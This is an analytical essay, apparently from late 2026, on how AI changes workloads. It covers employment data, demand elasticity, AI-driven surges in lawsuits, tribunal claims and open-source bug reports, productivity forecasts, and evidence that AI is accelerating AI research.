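An organisation can also reduce its total hours by employing fewer people, even if everyone who stays works as long as before. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by adding up the hours worked at each workplace. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Rates of job creation and job loss didn't change detectably either.

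The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey mostly reported no effect on employment either. On average, they expect a 0.7% cut over the next three years, which would be seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. Most firms could make a cut that size by not replacing a few of the people who leave.

The evidence on young workers is more mixed. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of jobs held by early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Under the largest effect consistent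 with their estimates, chatbot adoption would explain only about 0.14 points of that fall.

Something else must explain most of the Danish decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the state of the economy may be responsible, or that employers, whether or not they had adopted AI, stopped hiring because they expected it to replace junior staff. They also cite Morgan Frank and colleagues, who argue that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The American figures are more recent, so AI may have begun to affect junior hiring after the Danish data end.

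Even if firms hire fewer young people because of AI, the total workload of their staff may not have fallen as much as payroll has. That depends on whether AI does the work that junior staff used to do, or whether older colleagues now work longer hours to do some of it.

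## Does cheaper output create more work, and who has to do it?

People who save time with AI mostly spend it on other work, and some of that work exists only because AI has made it quick to do. A manager who would never have asked for a second version of a report may ask for three if each takes ten minutes. Economists use a number called elasticity, written ε, to measure how strongly demand responds to price. If the price falls by 1%, people buy about ε% more.

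Suppose AI cuts the time for each unit of work to a fraction f of what it was, and the price falls in proportion. If elasticity is constant, volume rises to f^(−ε) times its old level. Total hours are volume multiplied by time per unit, so

> hours after / hours before = f × f^(−ε) = f^(1−ε)

For a tool that cuts the time per unit by 30% (f = 0.7), this gives:

| Elasticity | Volume, relative to before | Total hours, relative to before |
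|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.20 |

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost and that buyers get the whole saving. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by 15% instead of 30%. At an elasticity of 1.5, volume then rises by 28% and hours fall to 0.89 of what they were. Hours would grow only if elasticity exceeded about 2.2. If the seller keeps the saving as profit, the price and volume stay the same and hours fall to 0.7 of what they were. Elasticity is hard to measure inside an organisation, because people often pay nothing for a colleague's work and are limited instead by the wait or the awkwardness of asking.

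The idea goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal. He noted that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, while their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. In the formula, an elasticity of about 3 would produce that increase. But railways were spreading over the same period and would have raised the demand for iron anyway, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

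Demand is most likely to grow where people are already waiting. Suppose a team receives 100 requests a week, can handle 100, and has a backlog of 500. With f = 0.7 it can handle 143 a week, so it needs about 12 weeks at full hours to clear the backlog. Its hours could fall by 30% only after that. Waiting patients may explain some of the extra clinic visits handled by doctors with AI scribes.

Other demand has a limit. A company needs one payslip per employee each month, however cheap payslips become. Elasticity can also change over time. The economist James Bessen has shown that jobs in American cotton weaving grew for decades as machines cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth, because people who owned few clothes bought more. Once most people had enough cloth, further improvements reduced employment.

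### When only the sender saves time

In the simple formula, a speedup raises total hours only if demand responds fairly strongly. A much weaker response is enough when one person sends the work and another has to deal with it. Suppose an application takes an hour to write and an hour to read. AI cuts the writing time to 12 minutes, and at an elasticity of 0.5, people send 2.24 times as many applications. For every application sent before, writers now spend 27 minutes instead of 60, while readers spend 134 instead of 60. The combined time rises from 120 minutes to 161.

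*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives an early example. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting them. Courts generally can't stop accepting filings in this way.

### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The number of these cases in which a party had no lawyer had been stable for nearly two decades.

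| | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year with a self-represented party | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Entries in the court record in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| The same, per case in which both sides had lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

An entry can be a motion, a reply or a judge's order. There were more self-represented cases and each produced more entries, so their total entries per court rose by 158%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 cases for 2026 as of May, ahead of the previous year's pace if the count starts with the fiscal year in October.

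Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. But the pattern is consistent with that explanation. Almost all the growth came from people starting lawsuits rather than defending against them. It occurred in nearly every state, and mostly in types of case where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The self-represented share of complex cases, such as patent disputes, barely changed.

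*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison group. The self-represented share of other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to this group, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is limited because most prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise.

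Attempts to detect AI in the complaints leave more doubt about the size of its role. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, so the extra cases make up about 35% of the new total. But in the two categories where he examined the text, only 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard court form showed signs of AI beyond what the same test flagged before ChatGPT. The test would miss people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves. Other causes may also have contributed to the increase. Signs of AI are becoming more common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found them in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection.

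Most of these lawsuits seem to be additional work, since lawyers are handling almost as many cases as before. Cohen-Sasson finds that cases with lawyers fell by only 3.2%, while Shah and Levy see no decline. Zhang and colleagues also find that household spending on legal services remains above its pre-pandemic trend.

In their model, suing without a lawyer is worthwhile if the value of the claim multiplied by the chance of winning exceeds the cost of preparing it, so cheaper drafting brings in new claims. With a 10% chance of winning and $2,000 worth of effort, the claim has to be worth more than $20,000. If AI reduces the effort to $500, the threshold falls to $5,000. The plaintiff doesn't count the time that judges and defendants will spend on the case.

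Judges, court staff and defendants handle the extra volume. The number of federal judges, which Congress sets, has hardly grown for decades. Even so, self-represented cases take no longer to finish than before, and the number resolved within 180 days has risen from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. Staff may be working longer or spending less time on each case, or they may have had time to spare. Shah and Levy count entries rather than hours, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

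Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Bloomberg Government that these cases can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, partly because the plaintiffs file so many motions, though this is only one lawyer's estimate (*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed replies from people without lawyers, but she also described a brief that seemed sensible until she found that it cited cases that don't exist (Bloomberg Government, *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*).

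Some courts have restricted or warned individual litigants. In November 2026, a Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing papers himself after he allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A judge in British Columbia warned in October that courts can't give such filings "an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). These measures can stop someone who files hundreds of documents, but they will do little about the overall rise if it comes mainly from new people. Cohen-Sasson finds that complaints with signs of AI are especially likely to come from first-time filers.

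### Australia's employment tribunal

The Fair Work Commission deals with disputes between Australian workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal. Until 2023, it handled about 30,000 matters in a typical year, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,075 applications in the year to June 2025 and 44,039 in the next ten months, a rate of about 53,000 a year.

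The Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI is the main cause of the growth, in a speech quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He first suspected AI because so many applications contained AI-generated language. Recent laws also gave the Commission more kinds of dispute to handle, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports his reply that the growth is in traditional claims, such as unfair dismissal. That makes the new laws an unlikely cause, though it doesn't rule out others, such as employers dismissing more people.

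The General Manager's statement mentions other sources of strain on staff, including a tight budget, several large cases about pay and working conditions, and about 1,400 decisions on jurisdiction that followed from a court ruling. More applicants now come without a representative, and they need more help with the process.

The Commission can't turn applicants away, so it has tried to spend less time on each claim. In a pilot, staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has written a response, and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest this can end many cases quickly. A bill introduced in June would let the Commission decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims (Rose, 2026, *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*). Since October 20, anyone who uses AI to prepare documents for the Commission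 has had to disclose it and verify the content (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). This rule returns some of the checking to the sender, but someone still has to catch false declarations.

The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* mentions similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority.

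### Bug reports and code for open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project or report a bug in it, but a small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, has to review the submissions. The open-source project curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay a reward, or bounty, for reports of security flaws.

In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% of that year's reports looked like low-quality AI output, and only about 5% had turned out to describe a real flaw. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour each. On those figures, the team spent roughly 35 person-hours reading reports for every real flaw it found. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong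 and Treude, 2026) says that the Log4j and Godot projects reported similar problems.

AI-assisted reports can also be useful. Later in 2025, a security researcher sent curl a long list of possible bugs he had found with AI tools, and Stenberg's team fixed dozens of them. The researcher knew enough to judge the tools' output, so the maintainers didn't have to do all the checking.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), from the same team as the Baltes study, points out that bounties and public contribution counts reward quantity. Ending a bounty removes one of those rewards for good and bad reporters alike. Projects have also restricted code contributions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) lists projects that close some pull requests automatically, limit how many each person can submit, require prior approval or no longer accept any. Nobody has yet measured how many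 useful contributions these rules keep out.

The most detailed estimate of the burden on maintainers comes from a study of a much earlier tool, the first version of Copilot. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. Copilot was released as a limited preview in June 2021 and officially supported only five programming languages, so the study used difference-in-differences to compare projects and people working in those languages with those working in other languages.

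After the release, the least active quarter of contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests needed 2.4% more follow-up changes before the project accepted them. The most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code).

Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing other people's AI-assisted code left experienced developers with less time to write their own. By their estimate, an experienced contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. But each extra review would have to take as long as 16 commits to account for the drop, so something else probably explains most of it. The evidence for extra reviewing is also weak. When the researchers analysed all contributors together, the difference between experienced contributors and the rest was significant only at the 10% level.

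Today's agents can write whole pull requests, which the 2021 version of Copilot couldn't, so the burden could now be much larger. Baltes and colleagues studied 1,154 posts about the current problem on Reddit and Hacker News. Reviewers complained that they were the first people to read the code, and that contributors pasted the reviewers' comments back into an AI tool. The researchers found the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so they show what annoyed developers complain about, but not how common these problems are.

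### When colleagues pass on unfinished work

The same thing can happen inside a company. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues said the team was spending less time on development but more on review. Another team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. If each request takes 20 minutes to review, that is an average of an hour and 40 minutes a day per reviewer.

Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help the person who receives it. In a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers used respondents' salaries to put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee,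 or more than $9 million a year at a company with 10,000 workers.

The nine million dollars is spread over 10,000 people. At $40 an hour, $186 a month is a little under five hours for each person who received workslop. Averaged over everyone, including those who received none, it is about 26 minutes a week. British civil servants who kept diaries of their Copilot use saved about two hours a week after corrections. If the same people had both these savings and the average amount of workslop, they would lose about a fifth of the time they gained.

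BetterUp's survey is decent evidence that work often shifts between colleagues, but it doesn't reliably show how many hours this adds. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and remember how long the problem took to deal with. Someone annoyed by a document may overestimate how long it took to fix. The survey also doesn't show how much time people lost to bad reports before ChatGPT. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has some commercial interest in the problem. An employer could get a better figure by following a random sample of documents and timing everyone who works on them.

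### How much of the extra output is useful?

One way to judge whether a rise in volume is wasteful is to ask what would happen if everyone cut back together. If every job applicant sent half as many applications, employers would still fill the same jobs, so the extra applications cancel one another out, although no single applicant can safely send fewer. But if every clinic saw fewer patients, some people would go without care, so a rise in patient visits isn't necessarily waste.

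Among self-represented lawsuits resolved within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so more plaintiffs probably got something they wouldn't otherwise have had. Some defendants may have settled because fighting a weak claim would have cost more. Dismissals by judges also rose, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, and outright wins remained below 1%. Levy told MLex that it was therefore unclear whether people had gained substantively greater access to justice (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

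Every outcome became more common, so Shah and Levy see little sign that the average quality of cases has changed. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. The two findings are compatible, because if about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to notice.

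The growing number of documents per case is more likely to be wasteful. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which each side files more because the other does, without settling more disputes. Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, so self-represented opponents can't be the direct cause there. Lawyers may be answering more motions from each other or filing more because drafting takes less time, and either way the judge has more to read.

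### Can the receivers use AI too?

AI should be able to help people read the extra material it lets others send, but this only partly worked at the software company that set out to double its output. A study by He and colleagues found that the load on each human reviewer doubled even though bots wrote about half of all comments on the company's pull requests. This was also a favourable case, because one company employed both the senders and the reviewers, could change the rules for both, and would suffer the consequences of its own mistakes.

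Courts have less freedom to use AI, and Shah and Levy note that interim guidance prevents federal judges from using it to draft opinions. The Fair Work Commission is building an AI tool to help staff check workplace agreements and is considering an AI voice system for its helpline. Neither tool would decide dismissal claims, which have grown quickly. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts while calls were rising, which is a reason for caution about the voice system.

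How well screening works depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. Suppose 100 security reports contain five real flaws, as curl's did in mid-2025, and an AI filter correctly sorts 90% of both the real and the false reports. It would pass on 14 reports, so maintainers would have 86% less to read, but they would miss one in ten real flaws. A magazine could easily accept the same error rate when screening submissions. The rate may be too high for software on billions of devices, or for someone who has lost a job unfairly. Having people recheck the rejected items would prevent some of these mistakes but take up much of the time saved.

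Senders with access to the same kind of filter can also revise a report until it passes, which will raise the share of bad reports that get through. A document's appearance is already a poor guide to its quality. Complaints with signs of AI use contain many more citations than others, yet judges dismiss them more often. Software can quickly check whether a cited case exists, which would have caught the problem in Scanlon's brief. It is harder to decide whether the case supports the argument, which is most of a court's job.

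Where AI screening isn't good enough, receivers can charge more for submissions. But filing a federal lawsuit already costs $405, and the number of cases still rose by almost 80%. A fee high enough to stop weak claims would also keep out people with strong claims and little money.

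## What do these findings imply for how fast work will be automated?

Field studies show that people don't delegate every task a model can do, that delegating a task doesn't always reduce the human hours it takes, and that saving hours doesn't always lead employers to need fewer people or produce more. Many forecasts of automation start from what a model can do and assume all three steps will follow, each of which sounds likely on its own.

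| Step in the forecast | What field studies found |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task, so people delegate it | Physicians in a randomised trial used AI scribes in about 30% of visits |
| People delegate the task, so it takes fewer hours | Corrections for unused output and extra tasks cut British civil servants' average saving from about 63 minutes per use of Copilot to 27 |
| The task takes fewer hours, so people work less | 85% of Danish chatbot users put the saved time into other job tasks |
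| The work takes fewer hours, so jobs disappear | 21% of customer service leaders said they had cut staff because of AI |

These losses compound. Suppose a model can do 60% of a department's work, people delegate half of that, each hour of delegated work saves 40 minutes after checking, and managers turn half of the saved time into staff cuts. Staffing then falls by 10%, so a forecast that assumed a 60% fall would be six times too high.

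Improvements in delegation and time savings also multiply. If people delegate 90% of what the model can do and save 54 minutes per delegated hour, the cut in work grows from 10% to 24%, even though the model can do only the same tasks as before. So employment could respond late and then quite fast.

### Ten times faster at coding, 1.37 times faster overall

The same caution applies to a single workflow. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to ship a feature and becomes ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of

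> 1 / (0.70 + 0.30/10) ≈ 1.37

Making coding another ten times faster would raise the overall speedup to only 1.42 times. Making everything else 1.25 times faster would raise it to about 1.69 times, so faster reviews and approvals matter more to a forecast than the next improvement in coding.

The law assumes that the other 70% takes as long as before, but people can rearrange that part. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code points out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and can't do less of it per line of code, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that this assumption failed somewhere. Researchers may have found ways to spend less time planning and discussing each change, or they may be writing a lot of code that isn't worth much. Another commenter describes something like the second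 possibility. Their team can test more product ideas in code, but finds good ones about as often as before.

Amdahl's law is therefore a good guide to how soon a particular feature will ship, but a company that spends a few years reorganising may exceed the limit the law implies.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, people's use of those products, and the changes to organisations and laws that have to follow. A breakthrough in methods can happen quickly without speeding up the later stages much.

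The field evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adapt slowly. Even a software company that put no limit on AI spending needed ten months to double its pull requests per developer. The evidence for slow uptake is weaker, since professional use of generative AI in Denmark more than doubled in about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that many of those users only ask a chatbot an occasional question. This is one reason a forecast shouldn't treat the number of people who use AI as a measure of how many hours they use it.

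They also expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. But hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly because a clinician checks every note, and this checking limits how much time the scribes save.

The comparison with electricity is probably the weakest part of the argument. Factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only after their owners redesigned the buildings around them, which was about 40 years after the first power stations opened. A company can switch to a better language model in an afternoon. Changing its approval rules, contracts and habits will take longer, but there's no strong reason to think it will take 40 years.

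The economist Daron Acemoglu puts numbers on the slow case in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the US economy, and assumes that automating 23% of this would be profitable within ten years, which leaves about 4.6%. Early experiments suggested an average labour saving of 27% on such tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost, so the total cost of these tasks falls by about 14.4%. The effect on the whole economy is then

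> 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the total gain over ten years in output per unit of labour and capital combined, or less than 0.07% a year.

Several of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% share of affected work that is profitable to automate comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% labour saving averages the results of a writing experiment with ChatGPT and the customer support study, which tested a tool built on GPT-3. But even if automating half of the affected work became profitable and the labour saving rose to 50%, the gain would be about 2.7%, or under 0.3% a year. Acemoglu's estimate would be far too low only if AI affected much more than a fifth of all work, or if it sped up invention, which the estimate leaves out because it counts only cost savings on existing tasks.

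### How minutes saved become percentage points of growth

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used the same kind of calculation and got a far larger number. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude appeared to cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages, and concluded that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over ten years.

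Most of the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates comes from their inputs. Acemoglu uses a 27% saving on a small part of the economy, while Anthropic uses an 80% saving on every type of task that appeared often enough in the conversations. They also measure slightly different kinds of productivity, which explains a small part of the gap.

The 80% figure also leaves out most of the losses described above, such as any time people spend checking or fixing an answer after the conversation ends, and answers that are no use at all. In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted its estimate to account for how often Claude succeeded at each kind of task, which lowered it from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. Over ten years, the original estimate would make the economy about 20% more productive, and the adjusted one about 10% to 13%. The adjustment still doesn't cover time spent checking answers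 that turned out to be right. However, the estimate assumes that models don't improve on those of late 2025, and they already have.

Forecasts also depend on the formula used to convert faster tasks into higher output. Suppose that tasks making up a tenth of all wages become five times as fast. If firms need every task in fixed proportions, the time for a unit of output falls by 8%, and the same staff can produce 8.7% more. If firms can shift towards the faster tasks, so that those tasks keep their tenth of the wage bill, output rises by 17.5%. Forecasters cannot determine which formula to use from experiments on individual tasks.

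### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that productivity figures can be weak even when a technology works well, because firms first have to invest in things that accountants mostly don't record, such as new procedures and training. During this period, firms seem to produce less with the same labour. When they later use what they built, productivity seems to jump.

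If a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, output might fall from 100 to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 are back at their usual jobs, the new procedures work, and output is 115. Measured productivity has risen by 28% in a year, although the real improvement since the beginning is 15%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that after counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

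People often use this argument to support the case for slow change, but it implies a delay followed by a surge. Flat productivity figures can't show whether AI is about to raise productivity or never will, because they are consistent with both. One way to tell the difference is to look for the hidden investment, some of which is visible. More than half of the customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had hired specialists for AI projects, and Danish workers reported new tasks such as writing usage policies. Nobody has shown that this work will lead to a surge, and some of it may be permanent upkeep.

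### Why field studies may understate the speed

Good field studies take years, and the models don't wait for them.

| Study | When people did the work | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: suggested replies in customer support | Mostly autumn 2020 to early 2021 | 2025 |
| Dillon and colleagues: Microsoft 365 Copilot | September 2023 to October 2024 | 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues: Alibaba's AI agent | August 2024 | 2026 |
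| Humlum and Vestergaard: Danish records | Up to December 2024 | 2026 |
| He and colleagues: the company that doubled its output | Up to April 2026 | 2026 |

How much the lag matters depends on whether better models lead to bigger gains at work, and the evidence is mixed. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed little more than half the time of people with Opus 4.6, so a study of that task that was one or two model generations out of date would have missed a lot. At the software company, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and reached about 90%. Yet He and colleagues found that AI users' gains in output were not clearly larger after any of three major model releases. This is a weak test because the company's logs don't record which model each developer used. Still, the results suggest that developers can hand over much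 more of their work to AI without a matching increase in the amount they finish.

Short studies also miss gains that grow with practice. A one-month trial at the same company would have found roughly the initial 12% rise in output and missed most of the estimated gain. But He and colleagues describe the company as unusually favourable for AI and treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry, so other firms shouldn't expect to reach the same level just by waiting.

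Trials also miss people who don't want to work without AI, which is one reason METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the group's own trial design "now unreliable". This bias doesn't affect every field study. Most of the scribe studies, the British diaries and the Microsoft comparison relied on people who volunteered for the tool or chose to use it, which would make the gains look larger than they'd be for everyone.

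The most important gap in the evidence may be work that no person checks. Nearly all the studies in this field look at a person using a tool, so that person's time limits the saving. If an agent does a whole task and an easily run automatic test is enough to accept the result, that limit disappears. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a small example. Several teams at the company used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. As researchers turned to coding agents, attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel. Here AI took work away from colleagues, whereas in code review it moved work to them. A researcher can tell whether a fix worked by rerunning the experiment. The team that stopped its sessions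 spent the time improving other systems, so the company's total hours may not have fallen.

### How much agents could do alone in late 2026

The best public measure of delegated work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and had people judge whether a client would accept the result as no worse than a professional's. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

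That change matters a lot for workload. Suppose a client lets an agent try a ten-hour project first, and does the work by hand if the result isn't good enough. The attempt saves time only if briefing the agent and reviewing its work take less than the success rate multiplied by ten hours. At 2.5%, that is 15 minutes, which is hardly enough to write the brief, so trying an agent first would waste time on nearly every such project. At 41.3%, the rate 13 months later, it is more than four hours, so trying an agent first makes sense on many of them.

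The research group Epoch AI got a much less impressive result in November, when it tested six models on tasks its staff do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard for an employee on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which covered work such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also met 65%, and Fable 5.2 met 82%.

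One model matched professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects and on none of Epoch's tasks. These results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a file, while an employee has to know what colleagues have already tried and which findings matter. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch's standard is also all-or-nothing. A report that meets 82% of the criteria might need half an hour of editing or might have to be written again, and the score doesn't show which. Until someone measures how long the repairs take, we can infer little from these tests about how many hours of work the models save.

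OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up from November, presents data from actual use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

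These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all their work. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to avoid hopeless requests, but understates it if success has led them to attempt harder tasks. The September report suggests the latter, at least in part, since researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

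The report also shows that over half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first part of the year involved at least one human intervention. An intervention can be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how long these interventions took.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. An agent can run all night on an idea that a person would have dropped much sooner, so this does not amount to three extra colleagues per researcher. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make it about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). The implied figure should be somewhat lower, because large research teams probably lose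 less than 40% of their output when they lose 40% of their people.

### AI research is a special case

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence that AI can speed up a whole process, not only its easiest parts. METR staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause.

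Outsiders can check only part of this. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks sped up by a factor of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to interpret much of it. METR also says that AI working without people can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

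The assessment covers how fast benchmark scores rise. It doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers work fewer hours, and there's no reason to expect that they do, because a company racing to build the next model will use any saved time to go faster. At OpenAI, the amount of safety work rose by 77% from January to September, which the company attributes partly to hiring more people.

Still, a doubling would be hard to explain if AI had sped up only a small part of the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). By Amdahl's law, the share of the research that AI can't speed up would then have to be below 59% (1 divided by 1.7). That share could still be large enough to limit later acceleration, since a fixed share of 50% would cap the speedup at a factor of two.

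Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar point about computing power. Better AI labour has already sped up research a great deal without a shortage of computers for experiments. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow research once it reaches three or four times its old speed. He treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that it's unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work.

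Most employers can't copy the conditions at these companies. AI researchers can test many of their ideas automatically and change tools that don't suit their work. They also spend heavily on AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $48,000 in a month of 20 working days. The software company with the doubling target was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, even though it hadn't set a budget.

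### How timeline models use measured speedups

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the best-known model of when AI will automate its own development. One of the model's milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI system completes about half the time.

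Time horizons measure capability, and forecasters have to guess how long a horizon a model needs to replace an engineer. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one (for tasks done correctly 80% of the time) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was one reason his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

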